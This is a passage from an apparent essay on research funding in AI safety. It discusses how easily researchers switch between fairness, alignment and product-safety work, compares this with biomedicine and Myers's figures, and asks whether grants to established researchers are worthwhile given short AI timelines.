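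Switching is probably harder in one direction than the other, because the difficulty depends on how different the new work is from the old. Someone who audits credit scores would have to learn a lot before working on alignment theory. Someone who trains models on human feedback to study oversight can use the same code and much the same data to make a chatbot more polite. The difficulty of switching would therefore discourage fairness researchers from moving into alignment more than it would discourage alignment researchers from moving into product safety, which AI companies are willing to pay for.

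Students have less to lose by switching than professors do, since they have no laboratory and few publications. If switching later is hard, the first problem a mentor gives them could shape their work for years. Programmes would then get more existential-risk research by influencing the choice of that first problem than by trying to persuade professors to switch.

Switching topics is probably much easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. One piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a new topic may need different equipment. People who study bias and people who study deception can use the same models and chips. AI researchers also have to keep learning new tools even if they stay on the same topic, so switching adds relatively less work. In companies, managers can reassign them. Conversion and drift could therefore both be faster than Myers's figures imply,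 though nobody has repeated his study on AI researchers.

It is also less of a drawback in AI safety that a grant's effect fades after a few years. Four or five years is a small part of a biomedical career, but it covers several generations of AI models. If a funder expects dangerous systems within that time, paying an established researcher to work on existential risk could be worthwhile even if the researcher later returned to fairness.
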